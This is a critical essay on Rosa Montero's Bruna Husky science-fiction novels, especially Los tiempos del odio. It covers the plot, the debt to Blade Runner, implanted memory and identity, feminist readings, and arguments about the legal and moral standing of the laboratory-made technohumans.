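# Rosa Montero's Los tiempos del odio: technohumans, their rights and authoritarian politics

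## The novel, its author and the world in which it is set

*Los tiempos del odio* ("The times of hate") is a 2018 science-fiction thriller by the Spanish writer Rosa Montero. It is the third of four novels about Bruna Husky, a private detective in twenty-second-century Madrid. Husky is a technohuman, an artificial person of flesh and blood who was made as an adult in a laboratory and will die about ten years later. People in the novels also call technohumans "replicants", or "reps" for short. Technohumans have legal rights, but many humans hate them. In this book Husky has about two weeks to find her lover, a kidnapped policeman, while the democracy she lives in slides towards civil war.

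### Montero and the Husky novels

Montero, born in Madrid in 1951, studied journalism and psychology and has written for the newspaper *El País* since 1976. Her first novel, *Crónica del desamor*, came out in 1979. In November 2017 she received the National Prize for Spanish Letters. The prize recognised her novels, journalism and essays, according to *Los tiempos del odio* (2018), a press sheet from her publisher, Seix Barral.

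Most of Montero's books are not science fiction, but she had written close to the genre before. SF Encyclopedia's *Montero, Rosa* describes *Temblor* (1990) as a novel in which a mist gradually eats the world away. In Mondragón and Remón-Raillard's *Imaginaires apocalyptiques dans le monde hispanique contemporain* (2022), Anne Lenquette argues that Montero is fond of stories in which a world may end because they let her raise the alarm about the climate and the environment. Lenquette traces these stories from *Temblor*, a novel of initiation, through the realist *Instrucciones para salvar el mundo* (2008) to Montero's later fiction set in the future.

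Montero explains her use of a future setting by calling science fiction "a wonderful tool to talk about the here and now" in America Reads Spanish's *Interview with Rosa Montero*. Her remarks at the Madrid launch of *Los tiempos del odio*, quoted in Emilio Ramón García's chapter of Kietrys, Marchante-Aragón and colleagues' *Diversidad y pluralidad en el mundo hispánico* (2025), show what worried her about the present in 2018. She said that democracy was going through one of the worst crises in its history, that young people felt cheated and were falling for fanaticisms, and that 737 chief executives controlled the world's economy. Having grown up under Franco, she added, she knew that any democracy was a thousand times better than a dictatorship. Ramón García concludes that science fiction of this sort is best read as an extension of realist writing. Heraldo's review of the fourth novel,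 *Rosa Montero despide a su mejor 'alter ego' Bruna Husky* (2025), places her in the line of the American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin, who held that serious science fiction tries to describe what is already going on.

Montero has said that Husky is the character closest to her. Husky is a combat model, bigger and faster than most people and able to see well in the dark. She served the two years in the army that the law required and then set up as an investigator. She drinks too much and keeps her distance from both humans and technohumans. Ramón García sees her as the hard-boiled private eye of American crime fiction, moved forward a century or two.

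The series runs as follows.

*Lágrimas en la lluvia* (2011) takes place in 2109. Technohumans in Madrid are going mad and killing other people, then themselves. The head of the Radical Replicant Movement, which campaigns for technohumans, hires Husky to find out why. Meanwhile, somebody is rewriting the Earth's central archive, and both the killings and the rewriting are connected to a conspiracy to place humans above technohumans.

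In *El peso del corazón* (2015), a case that looks simple turns out to involve international corruption, which stems from illegal nuclear energy from the waste store at Onkalo, a real site in Finland. Husky also takes charge of a small girl, Gabi, who has received a heavy dose of radiation.

*Los tiempos del odio* followed in the autumn of 2018, on 30 October according to the press sheet or in November according to the book's imprint page.

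*Animales difíciles* (2025), the last book in the series, is set in 2111. Garcia Higueras (2025), introducing an interview with Montero, reports that Husky, now in a new body, joins Inspector Lizard to find out what lies behind a young man's attack on a large technology company. Artificial intelligence is an explicit subject of the novel. Marne points out in *Literary (Marta Marne) review of 'Animales difíciles', by Rosa Montero* that one of the novel's two epigraphs is a warning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom against creating something cleverer than oneself.

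Only the first two novels in the series are available in English. Lilit Žekulin Thwaites translated them for Amazon Crossing as *Tears in Rain* (2012) and *Weight of the Heart* (2016). Ramón García marks the third "not translated", and the SF Encyclopedia's entry, updated in June 2025, lists no English edition, so its English title varies. Ramón García calls it *Times of Hate*, the encyclopedia uses *Time of Hate*, and a notice of the Spanish publication, America Reads Spanish's *Rosa Montero releases "Los tiempos de odio" (Times of Hatred)*, gives a third version. Éditions Métailié has published a French translation, *Le temps de la haine*.

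### The world of 2110

Montero set out most of the history of her future in the first novel. By 2040, climate change was already killing people in great numbers. Teleportation then made distance irrelevant, and the powers of the Earth raced each other to seize the resources of remote planets. This "Cosmos Fever" became one of the main causes of the Robot Wars, which devastated the Earth from 2079 to 2090. People who teleport too often may arrive with an eye halfway down the cheek or without fingers, and those this has happened to are called "mutants". Humans also discovered three extraterrestrial civilisations, and in 2098 the nations merged into a single state as a defence against them. This state, the United States of the Earth, includes Madrid.

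Two other human states orbit the Earth. The Kingdom of Labari is a religious dictatorship with slave markets, where women live as slaves and the masters torture and behead people in the name of the one truth. The Democratic Republic of Cosmos, which grew out of the ruins of Russia, is a totalitarian state without private property. Lenquette reads the Earth, Labari and Cosmos as barely disguised versions of, respectively, the United States and Spain, the Islamic State, and Russia. For Labari at least, the clues are obvious. Montero has its founder born on 11 September 2001, and she took the kingdom's name from a friend, Nuria Labari, a journalist who had covered the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. Cosmos matters most in the third novel because it is moving towards open war with the Earth.

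In *Los tiempos del odio*, warming has melted the poles, flooded thousands of kilometres of coast and turned fertile land to desert. Madrid is normally stiflingly hot by late February, but in 2110 it has one of the short, severe cold spells that disturbed Arctic air now brings south. The best-known weather forecaster in the United States of the Earth is nicknamed "Apocalypse".

For ordinary people, access to water and clean air depends mostly on money. In the third novel, a company called AcuoSA controls the water. Most people wash in steam, paying with a rechargeable card whose price keeps jumping, and those who cannot afford steam use chemical sponges. Lenquette explains that across the trilogy the authorities divide living space into four zones by air quality. The poor live in zone 0, in places such as Africa and Latin America that serve as the world's rubbish dumps; the middle classes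 live in zones 1 and 2; and the rich have clean air in zone 3. Madrid is in zone 1. Armoured and electrified walls keep people out of zones they cannot afford, and those who get through anyway, often to protect their children's lungs, are known as "moths". Near the end of the first novel, the Constitutional Court rules that selling air is illegal. The ruling seems to have changed little, since the blurb of the French edition of the third novel, reproduced on the bookseller Readzis' page *Le temps de la haine*, still describes a world in which people have to buy both air and water.

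Extraterrestrials also live in this society, mostly at the bottom. The most common on Earth in the first novel are stateless refugees with six fingers and bluish skin so thin that their organs show through. Humans call them *bichos*, "bugs". One of them, Maio, plays the flute beautifully and becomes part of Husky's circle. So does Bartolo, a greedy and affectionate creature of a species called *bubi*, which people keep as pets although it can say a few words. Another friend, the elderly archivist Yiannis, lost his post in the first novel for trying to expose false entries in the archive. Together with Gabi, these three serve as Husky's family.

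### The plot of *Los tiempos del odio*

Montero opens with a human woman called Ángela, and Husky does not appear in the first chapter. Ángela is alone at midnight in a rented room of twelve square metres, in one of the cheap "hive" blocks on the edge of the city. She tells the mirror several times that "without love life is not worth living." A man has rejected her, or rather has hardly noticed her. She and everyone else consider her very ugly. Practically everybody in her society has had cosmetic surgery, but she has refused it because she wants someone to love her as she is. She horrified her own mother, and even the damaged and unwanted people in the institutions where she grew up agreed in despising her.

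She has long found consolation in numbers. She pictures her mind as a spinning solid with thousands of coloured faces and a formula at every corner, where the answers light up by themselves. For some years she earned a living from mathematics over the network, among people who admired her but had never met her. Then she fell in love with a neighbour, Ricardo. He was kind at first, then seemed afraid of her, and there was trouble with the police. Her therapists consider her passion obsessive, but she thinks it is the best thing about her. Two days before the chapter begins, she stopped taking her medicines because what others call getting well feels to her like being erased.

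At the end of the chapter, Ángela cuts a tattoo of the latest man's name out of her forearm. Montero gives only the name's length, ten letters. Ángela removes the whole rectangle of skin with a craft knife of the kind children use at school, washes it, wraps it in red tissue paper, puts it in a box with a purple satin bow and calls a robot courier. She is crying and smiling. The first person in the novel whom others treat as a monster is a human being, which is an odd way to begin a book about technohumans but, I think, a deliberate one.

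Then Paul Lizard disappears. Lizard is the police inspector who shadowed Husky as a suspect through much of the first novel, saved her life more than once, and became the person she is most afraid of needing. (Montero based his name on that of her husband, Pablo Lizcano, who died in 2009.) Husky learns from television that he is one of thirteen hostages held by a group of very young terrorists, the EJI or Army of Instant Justice, who plan to execute them one by one on live broadcasts. Some people who are short of air and water sympathise with the terrorists' demands. Fontana, in *Le temps de la haine*, a review of the French edition, puts the rate at one beheading a day, which leaves Husky at most a fortnight to save him.

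Since the first page of the first novel, Bruna Husky has kept an exact count of the time left before she dies of the disease that kills all technohumans. When this investigation starts, she has three years, three months and sixteen days left, and she now has to keep a second, much shorter count as well.

The search takes Husky from Madrid to a remote colony of the New Ancients (*Nuevos Antiguos*), a sect that has renounced technology. She also traces a hidden network of power whose origins, according to Seix Barral, lie in the sixteenth century. The French blurb adds that this network may control the technologies that produced her. Fontana's review partly supports this account, describing a move from a world that is falling apart to another under a merciless dictatorship, and an unexpected disclosure about Husky's origins.

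Meanwhile, populist anger grows, nobody trusts anybody, and Cosmos and the United States of the Earth are close to war. In the publisher's summary, a civil war only "seems inevitable"; according to Fontana, it soon breaks out. Late in the book, a coup and a general blackout bring Madrid to a halt, and Husky sets off with two companions through a dark, deserted countryside to find the terrorists before they cut Lizard's throat. Lizard evidently survives, since he works with Husky in the next novel.

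Husky herself dies unexpectedly, from a spider bite, but a transfer of data revives her in another body. In the closing pages the tally stands at three years, two months and twenty-seven days, less than three weeks below where it began. Lenquette observes that the private apocalypse Husky has been dreading through three books does not take place.

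## What technohumans are and what they owe to Blade Runner

In Montero's history of the future, a Brazilian bioengineering company called Vitae produced the first technohuman in 2053. Mining projects on Mars and two of Saturn's moons needed workers who could withstand the conditions. Vitae grew an organism from stem cells and matured it at high speed in a laboratory, and the result was almost identical to a human being. The company sold it as "Homolab", but the public preferred "replicant", a word from an old film. *Metaficcionalidad y detectives cibernéticos* (Morera, 2022) quotes the passage from the first novel.

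Husky took fourteen months to grow. Like all technohumans, she came to life with the body of a twenty-five-year-old and a job waiting for her. Her makers built her for combat, and they build others for mining or calculation. Cuadra (2022), in *Prosopografía y etopeya en el personaje de Bruna Husky de Rosa Montero*, notes that they no longer make pleasure models. Ten years after activation, technohumans develop the Total Techno Tumour (TTT). Their cells divide out of control, tumours grow through the whole body, and they die within weeks, at a physical age of about thirty-five. Morera gives technohumans a life expectancy of "twenty-five or thirty-five years", apparently mistaking their physical ages at activation and death for the length of their lives.

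Husky, a technohuman, is flesh apart from her implanted memory. Technohumans are therefore different from the robots in Montero's world, which are machines and range from couriers to the soft silicone companions mentioned in the fourth novel, *Animales difíciles* (Montero, 2025). They are also different from computer programs. The "flops" in the same novel are closer to programs, since they are human brains that float in tanks and are wired to quantum computers, but they began as ordinary people. Ciborrads are also human by birth, but they are less organic than Husky because they have replaced more of their bodies with machinery than the law permits.

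### Dick's androids and Scott's replicants

Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968) follows Rick Deckard, a bounty hunter who kills escaped androids on an Earth that war has left radioactive. Ridley Scott turned it into the film *Blade Runner* (1982), which replaced "android" with "replicant". Montero took the word "replicant" from Scott and borrowed much else from both Dick and Scott.

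| | Dick (1968) | Scott (1982) | Montero (from 2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | About four years | Four years | Ten years, then the TTT |
| Legal standing | Property; a free servant for each emigrant to the colonies | Slaves, whom the police kill if they come to Earth | Free people with legal rights |
| Memory | False memories in some androids | False memories, which can hide from replicants what they are | A false childhood that includes the truth about them |
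| Empathy | Supposedly absent, and the basis of the test for androids | Supposedly weak, but the leading replicant shows mercy | Plainly present |
| Who hunts whom | A human hunts androids | A policeman, perhaps a replicant himself, hunts replicants | A replicant detective hunts criminals |

The lifespans look like one idea with the number changed, but the reasons for them differ. In the film, the four years are a safety device, because replicants who lived longer might become dangerously independent. In Dick's book, the makers simply never solved the problem of replacing worn-out cells. Montero's TTT, a disease of cell division, is closer to Dick. (Ramón García's chapter in Kietrys and colleagues exempts Dick's Rachael, an android who works for the manufacturer, from the limit. That exemption belongs to the Rachael of the film's first release. Dick's Rachael expects to live about two more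 years.)

It is less clear whether the TTT is deliberate. Pardo-Fernández (2020), in *La replicante de Rosa Montero*, treats it as planned obsolescence, like that of a telephone. But the first novel makes it sound more like neglect. According to Ramón García (2024), in *Tears in Rain by Rosa Montero*, Husky learns near the end that some technohumans have lived for up to three decades, and that scientists do not work on the disease because a cure would not be profitable.

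Montero assumes from the start that artificial humans can feel empathy, an idea that Dick and Scott work towards. Dick's Deckard identifies androids with the Voight-Kampff test, a series of questions meant to show whether the subject can feel for others. He comes to doubt that killing them is justified after he meets an android opera singer and a human bounty hunter colder than she is. Scott goes further by having his chief replicant, Roy Batty, spare the man sent to kill him. Montero does without the test, since her technohumans can be recognized by their catlike eyes. When one of them insists that she is human, Husky tells her to look in the mirror. Husky's own empathy is evident when she nurses a dying lover.

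The hunting differs most from Blade Runner. Cuadra describes Husky as both Batty, the combat replicant, and Deckard, the detective. She carries a licence, and her living depends on staying on good terms with the police.

### "Tears in rain"

Batty's dying speech in Blade Runner gave Montero the title of her first Bruna Husky novel. After saving Deckard's life, he sits on a roof in the rain and lists things he has seen that humans would not believe, such as burning ships off Orion. He says that all those moments will be lost "like tears in rain". For most of the film he has been a killer whom other people talk about, and only this late speech makes it clear that a life is ending.

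Husky has seen the film, which in her time is a famous relic of the twentieth century. She thinks it gets androids wrong, but she knows the speech by heart. She is struck by how easily Batty dies, like an unplugged appliance. Her lover Merlín, a calculation technohuman, died of the TTT. As rain taps on the window, she remembers a night in Scotland, where they had gone for his last two months. He was dozing beside her, time seemed to stop, and there was a strange peace in the pain. She thinks of Batty's phrase and tells herself that all this will be forgotten too, even the suffering.

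Morera compares this scene with a voice-over in which Deckard describes watching Batty fight death all night. The parallel is attractive but doubtful. Morera credits the voice-over to the 2007 *Final Cut*, which has no narration; the lines come from an early version that the studio showed to test audiences in 1982. Husky evidently knows a version in which Batty dies quickly, since she would otherwise have no reason to envy him.

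In *Blade Runner* the detective has to find out who is a replicant, and by the end the audience may wonder whether he is one himself. Montero reveals at once that Husky is a technohuman, and lets the reader share her hangover and her fear of death on the first page. Jordi Costa, a critic for *El País* whom Cuadra quotes, complained that Husky thinks more like a twentieth-century social democrat than like an enigma from the twenty-second. He has a point, since Husky hardly ever seems alien, whereas Batty remains a little alien even when we pity him. Her ordinariness makes hatred of technohumans look absurd, which is presumably what Montero wanted, but it leaves little room for imagining a different kind of mind.

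### Counting the days

Unlike most people, Husky believes she knows the date of her death, and she works out how long she has left every morning, drunk or sober. The first novel opens with four years, three months and twenty-nine days to go, so she has already used up five years and eight months. Early in the second she has three years, ten months and eleven days. Throughout the third she has a little over three years left.

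One effect is that time becomes precious. In a passage that Pardo-Fernández quotes, Husky is stuck in a queue and thinks of humans as slow, heavy pachyderms and of replicants as fast, desperate tigers. Humans, with their enormously long lives, have time to wait.

Pardo-Fernández cites page 11 of *Los tiempos del odio* for that passage, which cannot be right. In the excerpt published by Seix Barral, Ángela is alone in her room on page 11, and there is no queue. Page 11 of the first novel does not fit either, because Husky is waking up there. If the page number is correct, the tigers must come from *El peso del corazón*. The mistake matters to anyone tracing how the countdown develops, because it moves a thought from the second book to the opening of the third.

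Another of Pardo-Fernández's quotations, which he places on page 43 of the third novel, fits much better. In it the count is three years, three months and fourteen days, two days lower than when the search for Lizard starts. Husky has been wondering whether manufacturers implant a chip that stops technohumans from killing themselves, to protect an expensive product. The idea makes her feel sick. She has more or less learned to live with a fixed date of death, but if the chip exists, she cannot even choose to die sooner.

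The second novel suggests that counting the years is more Husky's habit than a trait of technohumans. In it she meets another technohuman of her model who has the same ten years and does not count them. If a few technohumans really have lived for three decades, the date of her death is less certain than she assumes, and the ten years may be only a very bad prognosis.

### A childhood written to order

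A technohuman wakes up as an adult with no past, so a professional writer, called a *memorista*, invents a childhood and adolescence, usually in about 500 scenes. The manufacturer implants these memories to help the technohuman fit into human society. The Law of Artificial Memory of 2101 requires each technohuman's past to be different. Martín, in *El universo poshumano de Lágrimas en la lluvia*, interprets the law as a reference to Spain's Historical Memory Law, which dealt with the victims of the Civil War and the Franco dictatorship. Under both laws, the state regulates what people may remember.

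Every technohuman's invented childhood includes a scene in which the parents tell the child, at about fourteen, that he or she is a technohuman. Its formal name is the Revelation Scene, but people call it the "dance of the phantoms". Neither the parents nor the child ever existed, so technohumans learn from a false memory that their memories are false. Montero's technohumans wake up already knowing what they are and remembering how much it hurt to find out, whereas Scott's Rachael believes that she is human until someone proves otherwise.

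Husky knows her memories are false, but she still grieves for a father whom an invented murderer killed when she was nine, and she still feels the night terrors of a childhood she never had. Pablo Nopal, a novelist, wrote her memories. He lost his post as a *memorista* when he came under suspicion of murdering a rich uncle. For his last commission, he wrote more scenes than usual, made them more vivid, and took them from his own life. When Husky finds out that she carries those scenes, she senses Nopal inside her as a frightened boy and feels both disgust and tenderness.

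Martín compares the *memoristas* to parasites who live on in other people's heads at their hosts' expense. The comparison suits the sabotaged memories of the first novel, which destroy the technohumans who receive them, but it suits Nopal less well. Without his scenes, Husky would have woken up with no past, and when conspirators implant a second false memory in her, he uses the first one to bring her back to herself.

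Martín is more persuasive on human memory, which in the novel is not much more reliable than the technohumans' fake memory. The archivist Yiannis lost his son almost fifty years ago and finds that his memories of the boy have gone, as if someone had wiped a blackboard. Other humans pay to have memories of quarrels and dull parties removed. Husky says she knows her own memory is fake, and she bases her identity on something else: "I am my actions and my days."

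### Clara Husky and the second Bruna

Montero tests that answer in two ways. In *El peso del corazón*, an activist called Carnal introduces Bruna Husky to Clara Husky, who has exactly the same body. Carnal explains that manufacturers make twelve of each model, in this case Husky A to Husky L. Repeating a product is cheaper than designing a new one, and the manufacturers send the copies to different places so they never meet.

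Bruna and Clara are two of twelve technohumans with the same body design, but they are different people, and nobody in the book could confuse them. Clara takes everything literally and has no feeling for metaphor, but she understands complicated situations at once. She is the technohuman who does not count her days. Ramón García's chapter in Kietrys and colleagues attributes the difference to memory, since Clara did not get Nopal's unhappy childhood. That is probably most of the explanation, although Clara has also had several years of her own, and Bruna says a person is made of years. Clara dies at the nuclear waste site, killing the woman who has wounded Bruna, and Bruna cannot replace her with another copy, even though the makers may regard the copies as interchangeable.

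The second test reverses the first by keeping the memories and changing the body. Husky is revived by such a transfer at the end of *Los tiempos del odio*. In Cuadra's account, a company copies her memory chips into a new body from the factory. Heraldo de Aragón's *El mundo de mañana* (2025), a review of the fourth novel, says that a powerful poison nearly killed her after almost seven years in her first body. The poison fits the spider bite, and the timing fits the last count in the third novel, when she has lived six years and nine months.

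Critics disagree about who was responsible for the experimental treatment. Eva Cosculluela credits Yiannis in *La furia de vivir*, while Cuadra credits the company. Both may be right if the idea came from Yiannis and the company had the body.

It is a poor body by Husky's standards. The combat model stood one metre ninety tall, and the new one is small and weak, a calculation android with a photographic memory and extraordinary intelligence. She used to be a panther, she says, and now she is a squirrel. A passage that Pardo-Fernández quotes from the third novel probably shows her first attempt to make it hers. Somebody asks a tattooist for a single line running around the whole body, from the skull down over the left eyelid to the foot and back up behind. That is Husky's tattoo, but Montero describes the person asking for it as "the small android". Pardo-Fernández treats the scene simply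 as an account of the tattoo. It makes more sense if Husky is having her old mark put on new skin. (The page number he gives, 280, would then be wrong as well, because around page 345 she is still on her way to the rescue.)

The small android is Bruna Husky if, as the philosopher John Locke held, a person extends as far as her consciousness of her past. She remembers Merlín, Gabi and Lizard, and the transfer preserved her feelings and sensations as well as her knowledge. By Husky's own standard the answer is less clear, because she still has her days but can no longer do many of the things that made her who she was. The twelve copies raise another difficulty. If a technician can write her memory into one new body, another could write it into eleven more, and each would have an equally good claim to be Bruna.

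Cosculluela reads the change as a metaphor for ageing, in which people gain wisdom but notice and complain that they are losing strength. This seems right, and it explains why Montero did not give Husky another combat body. The transfer lets Husky live past the date she was first due to die, but she grows weaker while she still has years to live, which technohumans otherwise never experience.

### Bruna as cyborg and as woman

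Critics often call Husky a cyborg, though in the strict sense of a human with machine parts, the word fits the ciborrads better. These critics use it as the American theorist Donna Haraway did in her "Cyborg Manifesto" of the 1980s, for creatures that are both animal and machine and live in worlds "ambiguously natural and crafted". Haraway welcomed them because they upset the divisions between nature and artifice, and between man and woman. Pardo-Fernández applies this idea to what Husky does with a body that other people designed. Husky takes drugs that alter her senses, disguises herself, and has the endless line tattooed on her skin. Pilar Martínez-Quiroga, whose 2018 article Cuadra summarises, argues that because a factory made Husky, nobody can appeal to nature to tell her what a woman should be.

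The comparison with *Blade Runner* supports her. Scott's female replicants are a pleasure model, an exotic dancer and the detective's lover. Montero's heroine is a combat model, like Batty, and works as a detective, like Deckard.

In *Los límites de la otredad en Lágrimas en la lluvia*, Pardo-Fernández (2017) points out that science fiction often makes powerful women sterile, as if to punish them for their strength, and Husky cannot have children. But no technohuman, male or female, can have children, so her sterility is hardly a punishment for being a powerful woman.

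Cuadra goes much further and calls Husky an interesting but failed attempt to portray an independent woman. He sees a conflict between how she looks and how she behaves. She has a shaved head, muscles and very small breasts, and even her memories come from a man. In his view, Montero has freed her from femininity by turning her into a man. In love, however, he finds her thoroughly traditional. Lizard, who is taller than she is and twice as broad, opens official doors for her and repeatedly saves her life. She waits for him to pursue her, and in the third novel she dies for him and receives eternal life from a corporation as her reward.

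Lizard taps her phone and hides transmitters in her clothes. His spying tends to save her, so it works out well for him in the plot, but it probably shouldn't be seen as romantic.

Cuadra also relies heavily on a fable that Husky tells Gabi in the second novel, and this part of his argument is weaker. The fable is about double beings, each made of a dwarf riding on a giant's shoulders. Cuadra takes the dwarf for the woman, clever and dependent, and the giant for the man, strong and stupid. But Husky says in the fable that these beings have no gender, and the lines Cuadra quotes describe the giant as serene, sensual and brave, so the stupidity is Cuadra's addition. Husky, a combat technohuman who is one metre ninety tall, also fits the role of the dwarf poorly.

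His account of the third novel depends on a similar choice. A detective who dies crossing a collapsing country to free a captive lover is usually considered a hero. Because this detective is female, Cuadra sees a woman sacrificing herself, which comes close to the stereotype he is attacking. She also gets a smaller body, not eternal life, and in *Animales difíciles*, according to Heraldo de Aragón, she once again knows exactly when she will die.

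That novel appeared three years after Cuadra's article and is directly relevant to it. Husky loses her muscles and misses them badly, but she goes on working as a detective, which suggests that her independence did not depend only on them.

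## The rights technohumans have in law and how they are treated

### From slave labour to the Moon Pact

The first technohumans were slaves. Montero (2011) tells their history through an archive entry that Yiannis is editing near the start of *Lágrimas en la lluvia*, in the Earth's central archive. Within four years of the first model, there were separate lines for mining, calculation, combat and pleasure. Owners put technohumans to work in mines on Earth and in space, and on undersea farms. Nobody imagined that technohumans might have a say over their own lives.

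In 2060, android miners revolted on Enceladus, a moon of Saturn. A platoon of combat replicants went to put down the revolt, but they joined the miners and killed every human in the colony. The revolt spread and became the Rep War, which lasted sixteen months. Replicants were stronger, tougher and cleverer than the average human, but humans greatly outnumbered them. Replicants lived only about five years at that time, so one group of humans opposed any concession and wanted to keep fighting until the replicants died off.

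That plan failed, partly because the rebels captured several production lines and began making more androids. Some humans also thought slavery wrong and campaigned for talks, though their opponents called them *chuparreps*, "rep-suckers". In the autumn of 2061 Gabriel Morlay, an android philosopher and social reformer, became the rebels' leader and proposed a truce. Under the Moon Pact of February 2062, the rebels made peace in return for several rights. Morlay never signed it, because he had died a few days earlier at the end of his short android lifespan. Husky still swears by "the great Morlay".

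Technohumans gained full legal equality with humans thirty-six years later, under the Constitution of 2098, after their supporters had fought human supremacists in the streets of Dublin, Chicago and Nairobi. The constitution's drafters introduced the word "technohuman" because "replicant" had become an insult. Myriam Chi, who leads the Radical Replicant Movement, prefers "replicant" and says she is proud to be a "rep".

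### Equality in practice

Special rules still apply to technohumans. A committee, half human and half technohuman, decides how many to make each year and for what kinds of work. Because technohumans are expensive to grow, each has to work for the manufacturer for up to two years in the job they were built for, and then leaves with a modest payment to start a life. Husky spent this time at war, while a mining model would have spent it in a mine.

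The two years that technohumans must work to pay off the cost of their creation are a fifth of their lives. The same share of an eighty-year human life would be sixteen years. Both Chi's movement and the supremacists are challenging the special rules in court, presumably for opposite reasons.

Sanz Alonso (2019), in *Intersecciones humanas y no humanas en las novelas de Bruna Husky*, an essay on the first two novels, adds that technohumans may not travel to either of the states that orbit the Earth. She also writes that they do not have the same rights as humans on Earth. The Constitution does give them the same rights, although the two years of service partly support her claim.

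Most of the unequal treatment in the novels is illegal or informal. Sex between humans and technohumans was once a crime and is now disreputable, except in prostitution. Discrimination in medical care is more serious. In the first chapter of *Lágrimas en la lluvia*, a technohuman neighbour tears out her own eye on Husky's floor. Husky calls the emergency service, but the man who answers hangs up when she cannot find the neighbour's insurance number. She then calls the Samaritans, the only charity that treats people without insurance, though everybody knows that it takes humans first. After a long wait, another man asks whether the victim is human or technohuman. Husky tells him that the question is unconstitutional, and realises from his silence that her reply has given him the answer. He promises that they will come as soon as they can.

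Research on the TTT gets similarly little attention. According to Ramón García, technohumans make up 15% of the population, but less than 1% of the medical research budget is spent on looking for a cure. His later chapter in the volume by Kietrys and colleagues gives the figure as 1% of GDP. This is almost certainly a slip, since rich countries today spend only about 2 or 3% of GDP on research of every kind.

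The neglect looks even stranger given that technohumans make up 15% of the world's population. If they live for ten years and their numbers are steady, a tenth of them die every year, or 1.5% of everybody on Earth. That is about twice the share of the world's population that now dies each year from all causes. A disease on this scale should attract a lot of money, but the rule about service suggests why a cure would be unprofitable. A manufacturer gets two years of work out of each technohuman and nothing from the other eight, so it has no reason to want technohumans to live longer and be replaced later.

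### The case for equal standing

Montero never sets out a formal argument that technohumans are the equals of humans, but the novels contain the materials for one:

1. Technohumans feel, remember and fear death.
2. Anyone who can do these things has a claim on others, who may not hurt, neglect or kill them just because it is convenient.
3. Coming out of a factory does not cancel that claim.

The first premise is the easiest to accept, since technohumans are made of flesh and almost identical to humans. Any objection that their memories are fake applies only to their childhoods. Martín points out that Husky has also formed memories of her own, including the wars she fought in and the death of her lover Merlín. She tries to suppress them, but a fried seaweed sandwich is enough to bring back Merlín's face, deformed by illness.

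The second premise does not settle how strong the claim is. A human could agree that nobody should torture technohumans and still rank them lower. But it is hard to find a criterion that supports this ranking. If intelligence or strength counted, technohumans would rank above most humans. People who believe that all humans are equal despite their widely different abilities must already think that having certain capacities at all is enough for equality, and technohumans have those capacities.

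Hericio, the leader of the Human Supremacist Party, attacks the third premise. He calls the reps "a mistake of ours", the children of human pride and greed, and says he even pities them, but he still considers them monsters. Ramón García likens this attitude to Victor Frankenstein's horror at the sight of his creature. The comparison weakens Hericio's position, because Mary Shelley's creature has a strong complaint against Victor, who made him and then abandoned him. If humans made technohumans out of greed, humans are to blame for it and probably owe them something. Hericio reaches the opposite conclusion only by calling them monsters, and his only reason for calling them that is their origin.

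Husky's argument with Chi also provides a good answer to him. *La vida después del Antropoceno* (De Sena, 2024) quotes the conversation, in which Husky accuses Chi of wallowing in victimhood and behaving as though there were some merit in being what chance has made you. She is attacking pride in being a rep, but her point applies equally to pride in having been born.

Some humans in Montero's world make a more respectable version of Hericio's argument. They say that it was wrong to create a race of slaves and that the factories should therefore stop. Technohumans call this genocide. Morlay replied that nobody can uninvent what exists, and that his people are a new species that wants to go on living. His first point is weak, because people can stop making something they know how to make. His second is much stronger, because technohumans cannot have children, and if the factories closed, the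 last of them would be dead in about ten years. For them, a ban on production would be like compulsory sterilisation for humans. But every new technohuman starts life with a debt and a fatal disease, and Morlay does not explain why it is fair to create someone in that condition. The obvious solution is to abolish the debt and cure the disease.

### Who should be treated first?

The Samaritans have a better argument than Hericio, and Husky half accepts it. When there are too few doctors, it may be sensible to save a human who could live another fifty years before a technohuman who may have only months. She finds this bitter because she cannot dismiss it. Real doctors sometimes use similar reasoning, for example when deciding who receives a transplant.

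However, the Samaritans do not follow the rule that would justify them, which is to favor those with more years left to live. If they did, they would put a newly activated technohuman, who has ten years to come, ahead of a ninety-year-old human. Instead, they put humans first. The rule also treats the short lives of technohumans as a fact of nature, when hardly anyone has funded research that might lengthen them, so it uses past neglect to justify further neglect.

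Giving medical priority to patients with more years left to live would also harm humans. Ramón García notes that people in the most polluted zones live half as long as they otherwise would, so doctors who followed this rule would have to favour the rich over the poor. In *El peso del corazón*, Gabi has less than five years to live because of her dose of radiation and her lack of medical insurance. Husky notices that Gabi, a human child, has the life expectancy of a technohuman. Few people would give Gabi lower priority for treatment because she has so few years left.

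A narrower version of the argument still holds. If two patients were equally ill and a doctor could save only one, choosing the patient with fifty years left over the one with three months would not necessarily be prejudice. People can have equal standing without having an equal claim to every treatment. But the choice would be fair only if the doctor applied the same rule to everyone and the patient with three months left had been given a fair chance of a long life to begin with.

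### Products

Carnal, the activist who introduces Husky to her double in the second novel, says that to the manufacturers technohumans are just "a damned product". Technohumans now make up half the management of the factories, so some of the people who treat them this way must be technohumans themselves. In *Los tiempos del odio*, Husky suspects that there may be a chip in her body to prevent suicide. By law, a technohuman is free once she has served her two years. If the manufacturer has fitted her with a device to protect its investment and leaves it running for the other eight years, it has kept a kind of ownership of her.

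The first novel gives some reason to doubt that the chip exists. Its plot depends on technohumans who kill themselves, and Martín mentions one who murders two others and then drives a knife into his own eye. But those technohumans had received sabotaged memories, which may have overridden a chip, or the makers could have introduced the chip later. Husky does not know whether it exists, and that uncertainty is bad enough, because human beings can normally assume that no company has secretly decided what they may do with their own bodies.

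### The Human Integrity Law

Ciborrads hope to become completely artificial, but the law limits how far humans may turn themselves into machines. Ramón García explains in his chapter in Kietrys and colleagues that, under the Human Integrity Law, a human being consists of 1,000 "bios" and may not replace more than 60% of their organs. Transhuman, the main company in the replacement business, wants the law repealed.

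This law fits badly with the case for technohuman rights. If feeling, memory and the fear of death are what matter, a woman who replaces 61% of her organs has lost nothing important as long as she still feels and remembers. It would be absurd for a state that grants full rights to people made in factories to treat her as inferior because of what her body is made of.

The law makes more sense as protection against companies such as Transhuman. Poor people in Montero's world already damage their health for money. Mirari, a violinist, teleported too often because she needed money for a good violin, and she lost an arm and now has a mechanical one. Without a limit, employers might start to expect such replacements, and Transhuman would readily sell them. Even so, it is hard to see why the limit should be 60% rather than 40% or 80%, or why it should apply to someone who freely chooses the replacements.

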